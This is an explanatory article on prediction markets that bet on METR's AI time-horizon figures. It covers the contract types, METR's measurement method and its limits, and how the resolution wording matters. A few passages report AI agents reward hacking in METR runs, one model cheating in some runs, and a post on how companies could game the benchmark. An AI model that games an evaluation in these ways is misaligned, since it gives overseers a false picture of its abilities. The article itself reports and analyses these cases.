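# Prediction markets on AI autonomy milestones

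## What it means to bet on how autonomous AI will be

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out according to the answer to a stated question, usually about sport, elections or prices. Since 2025, a small group of traders has also used these markets to bet on how hard a task an AI system can finish by itself. Nearly all of those bets are settled using a number from one organisation, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research).

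METR tests AI models on a set of tasks, mostly software work, and measures each task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It then estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, had the longest horizon at the time, 59 minutes.

Josh You asked traders how far the record would move in a year in *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?*, a market on Manifold, a website where people trade in play money called mana (Ṁ). The market's web address contains the words "how-autonomous-will-ai-be", presumably from an earlier title. It is a range market, meaning that its answers don't overlap and together cover every possible result. The six answers are under 2 hours, 2 to 4, 4 to 6, 6 to 8, 8 to 16, and 16 hours or more. The only answer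 that pays is the range containing the highest horizon METR has reported by 30 April 2026 for any model released by the end of February.

Around January 2026, judging by traders' comments, "6 to 8 hours" stood at 57%, "4 to 6 hours" at 25%, "8 to 16 hours" at 13% and "16 hours or more" at 4%. The two lowest ranges were each under 1%.

A share in an answer pays Ṁ1 if that answer turns out to be right and nothing if it doesn't. At 57%, a share in "6 to 8 hours" costs Ṁ0.57. A trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to get back Ṁ0.70 per share on average, so she expects to gain Ṁ0.13 on each share she buys. A trader who puts the chance at 40% can buy a NO share for Ṁ0.43. It pays Ṁ1 if any of the other five ranges wins, which he thinks is 60% likely, so he expects to gain Ṁ0.17. Her purchases push the price up and his push it down. The price settles when no trader with mana to spare sees a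 profit worth taking, which is why 57% can be read as the traders' joint probability.

The six prices also have to add up to about 100%, as they do here. If they added up to 90%, anyone could buy one share of each for Ṁ0.90 and be guaranteed Ṁ1.

All this is only approximately true. A trader with excellent information but only Ṁ200 barely moves the price. Mana spent on a share also stays there until the market settles, so correcting a small mispricing may not be worthwhile. And a price of 57% still leaves a 43% chance of another outcome. In Manifold's February market, "6 to 8 hours" had fallen to 0.1% after METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours.

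### Play money, real money and plain opinion

Manifold gives each new user Ṁ1,000 in play money, so someone who trades only with that grant can lose standing on the site but no real money. On a real-money exchange, a winning contract pays a dollar and traders quote prices in cents. The two largest such exchanges are Kalshi, which developed in the United States, and Polymarket, which long operated offshore.

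Real-money markets attract professional traders. According to UA.News' *Institutional trading volumes on prediction market platform Kalshi rose 4,124%*, which relays reporting by Fortune, 822 institutional accounts traded on Kalshi in October 2026. Trading with real money is also costly, because Kalshi traders must put up the full amount they could lose. On Manifold, which uses play money, any user can open a market on any question without first persuading an exchange that enough customers will want it.

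Real-money prices need the same caution as mana prices, partly because the percentage Polymarket displays can differ from the prices available to traders. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed 65.5% for a valuation between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion, but nobody could trade at 65.5 cents. A Yes share cost 68.3 cents and a No share 37.3 cents, so a pair certain to pay exactly one dollar cost $1.056. Buying No at 37.3 cents amounts to selling Yes at 62.7 cents, and the 65.5% is the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3. A trader who thought the true chance was 67% therefore had no reason to buy either share.

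A LessWrong user named Nikola polled METR staff on how long the best 50% time horizon would be at the end of 2026, assuming METR was still reporting something comparable by then. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Traders in Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* put the same two probabilities at 71% and 23%.

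The poll and the market agree closely, but this is weak evidence that either group was right, because someone had posted the poll results in the comments under the market and any trader could have copied them. The poll counted each respondent once, while Manifold gives larger bets more weight. One trader offered to buy Ṁ10,000 of a single answer while another bet Ṁ30 against it, so the first had far more chance to move the price. Ideally people stake more when they know more, but they also stake more when they own more mana.

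Forecasting sites such as Metaculus fall somewhere in between. Forecasters submit a probability and can revise it as news comes in, and the site scores them on accuracy and combines their numbers into one forecast. They don't buy anything, so they don't need a counterparty who disagrees. Sometimes a prediction market and a forecasting site run the same question. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* pays according to how Metaculus resolves its own version. Manifold traders put the probability at 79% with roughly ten months of the year left.

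Surveys and markets can also share a question. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked in a forecasting survey how fast the horizon would be doubling in 2026, and took answers until 25 January. Traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* can revise their forecasts until the end of the year. This is probably the most practical difference between the two, because the horizon has jumped with single model releases.

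### The contracts on offer

Range markets on the highest horizon by a date are the simplest kind. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* follows the same pattern as the February one, with a useful addition: its creator translated the boundaries between ranges into doubling times, meaning how long the best horizon takes to double. The starting point is OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2.28 hours and came out in early August 2025. If the record stands at *H* hours after *T* months, then

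doubling time = *T* / log₂(*H* / 2.28).

Early August 2025 to the end of August 2026 is a little under 13 months. A horizon of 16 hours would be about seven times GPT-5's, or 2.8 doublings in that time, roughly one every 4.5 months. A horizon of 8 hours would mean doubling about every 7 months, and 24 hours about every 3.7 months. Around the start of 2026, traders put 68% on the two ranges between 8 and 16 hours, which correspond to doubling times between 4.5 and 7 months.

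In a threshold market, several answers can pay out at once. The end-of-2026 market that closely matched the METR poll has thresholds from "over 6 hours" to "over 50 hours", and a result of 11 hours would pay out on the 6-, 8- and 10-hour answers. The probability of a range can be found by subtraction. Traders gave 71% to more than 16 hours and 23% to more than 32, so they gave 48% to a final figure between the two.

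Other markets are about the doubling time itself. The earliest were yes-or-no questions. In April 2025, a month after METR published its estimate of one doubling every 7 months, traders on Manifold's *Will METR's "50%-task-completion time horizon" SotA double in under 7 months?* put the chance of a faster pace at 69%. (SotA means state of the art.) On Manifold's *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time*, traders bet on whether progress would fall back to a slower rate for at least four months before 2026.

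The 2026 version has ten ranges and a proper definition of doubling time. The calculation takes the models from the preceding 12 months that set a new record when they came out, fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons against release date, and divides ln 2 by the slope. This differs from a bet on the highest horizon because the timing of the records matters. Bayesian, one of the most active traders in these markets, compared a year in which the record stays at 5 hours until September and then jumps to 20 in December with one in which it climbs through 9, 12 and 15 hours to the same 20. A market on the highest horizon would resolve the same way in both years, but the fitted lines differ. The fit also gives less weight to a single fluke measurement at the end. At some point after early February 2026, traders put a 70% chance on a doubling time under 4.5 months, including 18%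 on under 3 months.

The fourth kind uses an 80% success rate instead of 50%. An 80% horizon is shorter than a 50% one for the same model and closer to what an employer would want to know, since few people delegate work that fails half the time. Max Lennartson, who comments on many of these markets, urged other traders to give it more attention because the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had started to rely on it. Another reason to prefer it may be that, as one commenter on the 3-hour question argued, the 50% measurement could become unreliable on METR's current tasks while the 80% one remained reliable.

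These are small markets. The counts below come from different days between about January and June 2026.

| Market | Form | Traders | Mana traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, best horizon, February 2026 | Six ranges | 67 | Ṁ49,000 |
| Manifold, best horizon, August 2026 | Six ranges | 32 | Ṁ9,200 |
| Manifold, best horizon in 2026 | Thresholds | 30 | Ṁ9,000 |
| Manifold, doubling time in 2026 | Ten ranges | 63 | Ṁ41,000 |
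| Manifold, 3 hours at 80% | Yes or no | 68 | Ṁ15,000 |

Even fewer people bet on questions about later dates. Accrue, a site that tracks prediction markets, shows ten traders for a Manifold question about what the leading horizon will be in January 2028.

### Which of them are about autonomy

Josh You's market describes the 50% horizon as "a measure of AI autonomy", but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI agent can act autonomously. The horizon measures task difficulty by how long the task takes humans. A model with an 8-hour horizon might finish an 8-hour task in twenty minutes, or run for a whole day and fail.

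Even so, the horizon markets are the closest available to a bet on autonomy. The AI agent gets roughly the instructions a human would get and has to finish the job. A trader who buys "8 to 16 hours" is betting on how much work a model can do without help, at least in software. The bet doesn't cover whether anyone will trust a model to work unsupervised, which depends on employers and regulators as much as on the model.

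Benchmark contracts concern general capability. A common choice is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. A model can do very well on these problems and still be poor at running a week-long project. In June 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* put the chance of a score of at least 80% on FrontierMath's hardest tier at 98.9%. The best score on that tier the previous December was 18.8%. The market is a long list of separate questions and drew 248 traders, several times as many as any of the horizon markets. One of its questions is whether METR's horizon will exceed 20 hours. Traders put that chance at 96%, close to the chances of Jensen Huang staying on as head of Nvidia (97%) and Dario Amodei staying on as head of Anthropic (95%).

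Struct's *Nothing ever happens AI edition* records a real-money Polymarket contract that bundled several benchmarks for 2025. Yes paid out only if none of the listed events happened by the end of the year. The list included a score of 90% on FrontierMath, 85% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and *Time* magazine naming artificial intelligence its Person of the Year. The price gave only the chance that nothing on the list would happen, so it was of little use to someone who wanted to know the chance of a single item, such as the FrontierMath score.

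Leaderboard contracts, which Kalshi has offered, pay according to a model's score in a public ranking. They track which model is ahead, or by how much, but a model can top a ranking of chat answers without being able to work alone for five minutes. Bets on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, measure autonomy even more loosely. A contract on whether a company will announce AGI settles on what the company chooses to claim. The long Manifold list includes a still less direct question, on whether Metaculus forecasters will, at some point in 2026, put the arrival of AGI before 2030.

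### Where the real money is

Neither Polymarket nor Kalshi seems to have listed a contract on METR's time horizon. The closest available real-money bets are about AI companies and their customers. Trading volume on Polymarket's contract on Anthropic's valuation had reached $319,365. *The AI Prediction Market*, from the publisher PYMNTS, sets out a plan by PYMNTS and the trading platform Crypto.com for contracts on AI adoption. These would settle on PYMNTS's own measurements of consumers and firms, but the contract titles were still placeholders.

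The industry is too large for lack of size to be the explanation. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) reports $123.6 billion in notional trading volume for October 2026, citing a16z crypto, a venture investor in the field. Notional volume counts each contract at its full payout, however little the buyer paid, and counts it again whenever it changes hands. The money at stake at any one time is far smaller. For one record week in June, a16z crypto's *Prediction markets just posted their third straight record-setting week* put volume at $14.4 billion and open interest, the value of positions not yet settled, at $1.6 billion.

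Most prediction market trading is on sports. UA.News reports that sports contracts and parlays (bets that pay only if several predictions are all correct) made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days to 20 November, while financial and economic contracts together made up less than 1%. Trading outside sports does not always go to important questions. *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's forecasting column, describes a $686,000 Polymarket contract on how many times Elon Musk would tweet in a week, more than twice the amount bet on Anthropic's valuation.

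Exchanges probably pass over METR's number partly because few people follow it. Companies have used Kalshi contracts to hedge against the price of cardboard and carbon allowances, but it is difficult to name a business that loses a known sum if the best time horizon is 20 hours instead of 12. The measurement might also be too ambiguous to settle a contract. The METR staff in Nikola's poll put only about 60% on the end-of-2026 question having an unambiguous answer, and one Manifold trader responded that a 40% chance of ambiguity "seems pretty bad".

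## METR's time horizon, the measurement that settles the bets

A trader who owns shares in "8 to 16 hours" wins or loses on a number that METR has to estimate from how AI agents do on its tasks. Reproducing the estimate takes little more than school algebra, and doing it once by hand helps to explain why METR can publish two figures for the same model that are hours apart.

### From tasks to a horizon

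METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they complete each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the length of the task. If one person needs 1 hour and another 4, the task counts as a 2-hour task, whereas the ordinary average would be 2.5 hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

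Each task has to be self-contained and have a result that a program can score. A typical long task is debugging a complex system where each fix exposes another fault. A thousand 1-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

METR then connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and returns their results. It runs this agent six times on every task, for about a thousand runs in total. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the work, and correct the score if necessary. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some models. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time horizon. However good a model is, a bet on the best horizon METR reports can't pay out on it unless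 METR tests it.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The method comes from METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). If *t* is the length of a task, *h* the model's 50% horizon and *p* its chance of success, then

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*β* × log₂(*t* / *h*))).

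When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and *p* is one half. The slope *β* determines how sharply *p* falls each time task length doubles. Fitting the curve means finding the *h* and *β* that best match all the successes and failures.

### A worked example

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 set a record on METR's first set of tasks in late 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%.

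Those two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve, because it has only two parameters. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and in the formula the natural logarithm of the odds equals *β* × log₂(*h* / *t*). So

*β* = ln 4 / log₂(289 / 27) = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.4.

Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third. An 8-hour task is 480 minutes long, which is 0.73 doublings above the horizon, so

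*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(0.405 × 0.73)) ≈ 0.43.

On METR's curve, the model completes 80% of tasks that take a person 27 minutes, 71% of 1-hour tasks, 43% of tasks that take a full working day, and 33% of 16-hour tasks.

A 50% success rate can mean that the model solves half of the tasks every time or that it solves every task half of the time. METR found a mixture of the two in GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

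The curve is also very flat. Near the 50% point, the success rate falls by about *β*/4, or 10 percentage points, each time task length doubles, so a 10-point error in the measured rate doubles or halves the horizon. Even a 5-point error would move a 6-hour horizon to about 8.5 or 4.2 hours, which would change the answer on a range market.

The 80% horizon has a further weakness because it comes from the same two-parameter curve. With *h* held at 289 minutes, a slope of 0.6 instead of 0.4 would have put Opus 4.5's 80% horizon near an hour. In METR's note on the method's limitations, one of the paper's main authors points out that a model can get better at very hard tasks and end up with a *lower* 80% horizon, because its extra successes flatten the curve. This may be part of why Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% while doing no better than older models at 80%. The note recommends a more flexible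 curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one, and describes the 80% figure, which traders in the 80% markets are betting on, as "kind of an afterthought/robustness check".

### Few long tasks, and a new set of them

METR's first suite had 170 tasks, and only 14 of them took people 8 hours or longer. To see how much the result depends on the choice of tasks, METR randomly resamples its tasks and runs, refits the curve each time, and reports the range that contains 95% of the estimates. For Opus 4.5, that range ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to about 21 hours, which overlaps all six answers in Manifold's February 2026 market. In the limitations note, the author wrote that he had "no idea whether Claude's 'true' time horizon is 3.5h or 6.5h".

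In January 2026, METR replaced the suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. METR's announcement lists 73 new tasks, 15 removals and changes to 53 others, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then retested 14 models, and some of the results changed a lot.

| Model | First suite, minutes (95% interval) | Time Horizon 1.1, minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
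| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

None of these models had changed. GPT-5's estimate rose 55% because METR tested it on a somewhat different set of tasks, so a market that counts doublings from GPT-5 has two possible starting points. The intervals got narrower at the top, with the upper limit for Opus 4.5 falling from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. That is still very wide for someone choosing between "4 to 6 hours" and "6 to 8 hours".

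Time horizon estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend got steeper. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 when measured from 2023, and from 109 to 89 when measured from 2024. It stayed at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, though METR reused the old values for the earliest models instead of retesting them.

In the new suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague whom the limitations note cites, has pointed out that if the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

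METR also switched to different testing software and used it to retest five models on the original tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose by a third, from 122 minutes to 164, while Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. Both changes are well within the intervals, and METR attributes most changes of this sort to chance.

METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026 with a horizon of about 14.5 hours. On 3 March it corrected an error in the regularization, a penalty that stops a fit from choosing extreme values, and the figure fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. Too strong a penalty flattens the fitted curve, and for a model that succeeds at most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length, which would explain why the correction lowered the figure. The estimate fell by 17% without anyone running the model again. How such changes affect a payout depends on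 the wording of the market.

Even the corrected figure was imprecise. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein told Lee that the measurement was extremely noisy.

### How much of the trend survives

Measurement errors affect the doubling time much less than the individual horizons. METR's model horizons range from about a second to many hours, so an error large enough to change the outcome of a bet on one model barely changes the slope of a trend line fitted to all of them.

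ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the trend by dropping the assumption that METR knows exactly how long each task takes people. Some tasks had only a few successful human attempts, and METR ignores failed attempts on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the task times, as large as the typical difference between two people, moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. He couldn't test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

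Doublings of the time horizon also may not all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, fitting a curve rather than a straight line to the relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI. The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat, meaning that a 30-minute task was barely harder for the models than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, so METR's trend since 2024 begins in the flat range, which could partly explain why the doubling time is as short as 89 days.

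Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI capability, including time horizon, has a true interval scale. On such a scale, each extra unit always means the same amount of change, as with degrees Celsius. This undermines many claims about AI "improving exponentially" but matters much less for the bets. A market on whether METR will report 16 hours can settle on the published number even if nobody knows how much better a 16-hour model is than an 8-hour one.

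### What happens above 16 hours

A larger task suite helped for only a few weeks. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR already described Time Horizon 1.1 as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of it. Once a model succeeds more than half the time even on the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where METR has no results to locate the crossing precisely.

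On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. The top answer in Manifold's February market, "16 hours or more", starts at that same limit. METR gave three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how the runs in which the model cheated are scored.

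The Mythos Preview result caused some alarm online. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the model had "broken" the graph only at the 50% level, and that the same tasks left plenty of room at 80% and more at 95%. He's right about the remaining room, which supports the traders who prefer 80% markets. But there are also too few tasks to measure horizons at much higher reliability. The limitations note estimates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

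METR has also tried measurements that don't need a pass mark. One of them, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which people and AI agents would cost the same to make the same improvement. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from 45 minutes to under 2. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR put the human cost of a further 1% speedup at very roughly $2,500. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

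Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks, including a version of the speedrun and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, which is a different question from how long a software task it can finish. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

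METR revised the time horizon again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for publicly available models on work relevant to AI research, and the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that take people far longer than the old ones and others that are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

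The models did much worse where success was a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are hard to express in hours, since a model that never produces a useful design has no length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A trader could correctly predict that the horizon would pass some number and still learn nothing about how well models do this kind of work.

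### How much of this is autonomy

The horizon depends heavily on the type of task. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software work, but horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at seeing what was on the screen. The limitations note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

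Even within software, METR's tasks are less messy than a real job. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, bases much of his case on differences that METR's own paper lists. A program scores every task, so there is little room for value judgements. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to conserve a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a mistake. An unsupervised employee faces all of these demands, and Witkin concludes that we learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

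METR concedes most of the premises. The agents it tests do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when someone assesses the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. METR also says that a 2-hour task is one a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours, and that someone who already knows the project might need much less time. But "almost nothing" seems too strong, because an agent that could barely finish a 4-minute programming task in 2023 and can finish many 8-hour ones in 2026 has become more autonomous in at least one kind of work. It is unclear how far that carries over to other kinds.

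Witkin also objects that METR timed only a few people, drawn from its own circles, who don't represent human workers in general. This matters a lot for the claim that a model has a horizon of 5 hours rather than 10. According to the limitations note, top engineers would indeed have been faster, and reasonable choices about timing could shift horizons by more than 25%. On ErnestScribbler's figures, though, even a much larger error would barely change the doubling time. The objection therefore applies more to the individual values than to the trend, and most of the markets are about individual values.

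AI companies could also raise a model's measured time horizon without making it more autonomous. In *How to game the METR plot*, Shashwat Goel found only a handful of tasks between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours long in the first suite, many of them cybersecurity contests in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored zero on METR's six tasks of 2 to 4 hours. Goel suspects that it failed because Anthropic was cautious about teaching hacking skills, not because the tasks were long. If so, a company could gain hours of measured horizon by training its next model on such contests, and it would know what to train on because METR publishes descriptions of many of the tasks.

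Goel shows that this could happen but doesn't show that anyone did it. The larger suite of January 2026 makes it harder, because each task counts for less. Yet a milder version is probably unavoidable, because METR's tasks are problems that a program can check, and AI companies train models heavily on such problems through reinforcement learning. In this method, the model tries repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. According to the limitations note, tasks of this kind will tend to overestimate how well models do in real work, unless METR can build more realistic ones than the companies use for training.

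### Benchmark hours and working hours

Until September 2026, AI companies had published little internal data to compare with the benchmark. OpenAI then began publishing how often its coding agents complete real research tasks without help, grouped by how long each task would take a person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) updates those figures, reporting that success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of 4 to 8 hours.

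METR's formula can turn these results into a rough horizon. If each group sits at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the curve through the two March points crosses 50% at about 50 minutes, and the October curve does so at about 2 hours 15 minutes. The horizon would then be doubling every 5 months, which is close to METR's pace, but both estimates are far below the 16 hours METR had already reported for Mythos Preview in the spring.

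Success rates also vary widely between kinds of work, which an average doesn't show. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. How long a task takes a person isn't enough to predict whether an agent will manage it.

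Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes the strongest claim from this data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, which has published similar figures. The OpenAI number is higher than the raw data would give because he allowed for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. He compares both numbers with what METR's benchmark should show for current models. METR has trouble measuring those models, so he estimates their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each doubling of the 80% horizon has corresponded to a rise of about five points on the index. His estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's real-work figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and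 October than the benchmark trend would predict.

Naam attributes part of this gap to whom METR times: capable people who are new to the project. An expert in the field could be up to ten times faster, so a task that METR rates at 5 hours might be recorded as 30 minutes at OpenAI. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would still leave the benchmark figures three or four times too long. The comparison also relies on one estimate built on another, since METR never measured the horizons that Naam compares with the real data.

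The slow growth he describes depends on using the 80% success rate. Extending the two rough curves above to that level gives about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, while the 50% figure more than doubled. These extensions go well beyond the data, so they are weak evidence. Still, it's quite possible for agents to improve quickly at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones, and METR's own curve for Opus 4.5 had that shape.

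Researchers may give agents different tasks as the agents improve, OpenAI cautions, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. A fixed benchmark avoids this problem. OpenAI's success rates will understate the improvement if researchers start delegating harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if they learn which tasks suit an agent.

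METR's investigation of Anthropic points to a larger effect than a 16-minute horizon would suggest. Its main finding, as Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) Outsiders can't fully check the finding, because Anthropic had METR redact some of the key evidence. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

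Both findings could be true. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, according to iXBT. A researcher with four agents can tolerate many failures if she can spot them quickly, so agents can speed up research long before anyone would let them do it unsupervised. But a horizon twice as long doesn't necessarily make her twice as fast. According to the limitations note, an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

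## How the questions are worded and resolved

A market resolves according to its written rules, so traders who agree on what METR will publish can still disagree about which bet wins. The rules of Josh You's February 2026 market on Manifold are only a few short paragraphs long, but most of their phrases prevent a possible dispute between traders.

### The February market, clause by clause

The market pays on the highest 50% horizon METR has reported for "any AI model", from any company. On a plain reading, a combined horizon for several models doesn't count. METR had once calculated one by counting a task as solved if any agent had solved it in any run. According to a commenter, this came to 16 hours. It was much longer than any single model's horizon at the time, but the market couldn't have paid out on "16 hours or more" on the basis of that result.

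A company has to release the model by 28 February 2026, and METR has to report the model's horizon by 30 April. A trader called jim asked whether a model would count if it came out in time but METR tested it later. The reply, in an earlier copy of the market on Manifold, was that only METR's figures as of 30 April matter, so a later test counts if METR reports the result by then.

The two-month gap gives METR time to run its tests, though it isn't always enough. METR's log of updates lists Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, 15 days after its release. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and METR didn't add it until 3 February, 77 days later. With the same delay, a model released on the last day of February would have missed the reporting deadline by 16 days.

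The wording is slightly ambiguous when METR corrects a figure. The "highest" horizon reported "as of" 30 April could mean the highest figure METR had ever published by then, or the highest after corrections. METR first reported 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and cut this to 11 hours 59 minutes in March. Both figures fall between 8 and 16 hours, so the ambiguity made no difference. If METR had first reported 17 hours and made the same 17% correction, the two readings would have led to different answers.

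A trader called Terminator2 raised the question of METR's confidence interval, which for Opus 4.6 initially reached 98 hours. He argued that the central estimate counts because it is what METR "reports". This must be right, because otherwise the market could hardly ever resolve. Even after the correction, the interval Lee gives, 5 to 66 hours, overlapped four of the six answers.

You's rules also specify that the figure must come from "the most comprehensive set of tasks" METR reports. A July 2025 copy on Manifold already had this wording, six months before METR replaced its first task suite. METR (2026) notes in its announcement of the new suite that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition", so the choice of suite can affect a payout. The switch needed no new ruling because You had said in advance which suite would count. If he had named the original suite, Opus 4.6 might not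 have counted, because METR's figures on that suite only cover models from 2019 to November 2025.

Each range includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one. One trader asked whether a horizon of exactly 6 hours would count as "4 to 6 hours", but it would count as "6 to 8 hours". The August market shows that this rule matters, even for a measurement with such wide error bars.

The last clause allows for cancellation if METR stops publishing a single horizon for all its autonomy tasks and reports only separate results for different kinds. You wrote, "I might N/A in that scenario". An N/A resolution reverses the trades, so people who were right get no profit and people who were wrong get their mana back. The word "might" leaves the choice to You, and everyone with a losing position would then have a reason to ask for an N/A resolution.

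In the last available copy of the market, which predates the resolution, "8 to 16 hours" stood at 92%. The rules also point to that answer. METR added two more models in April, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it didn't post its warning about measurements above 16 hours until 8 May, so neither model is likely to have exceeded that limit.

### Three designs

In range markets like You's, traders bet on which range the record will fall in on a given date. Exactly one answer pays out, so the creator has to resolve all the answers at once. When a trader pointed out that "under 2 hours" was already impossible, another replied that Manifold doesn't allow one answer to resolve early in this kind of market.

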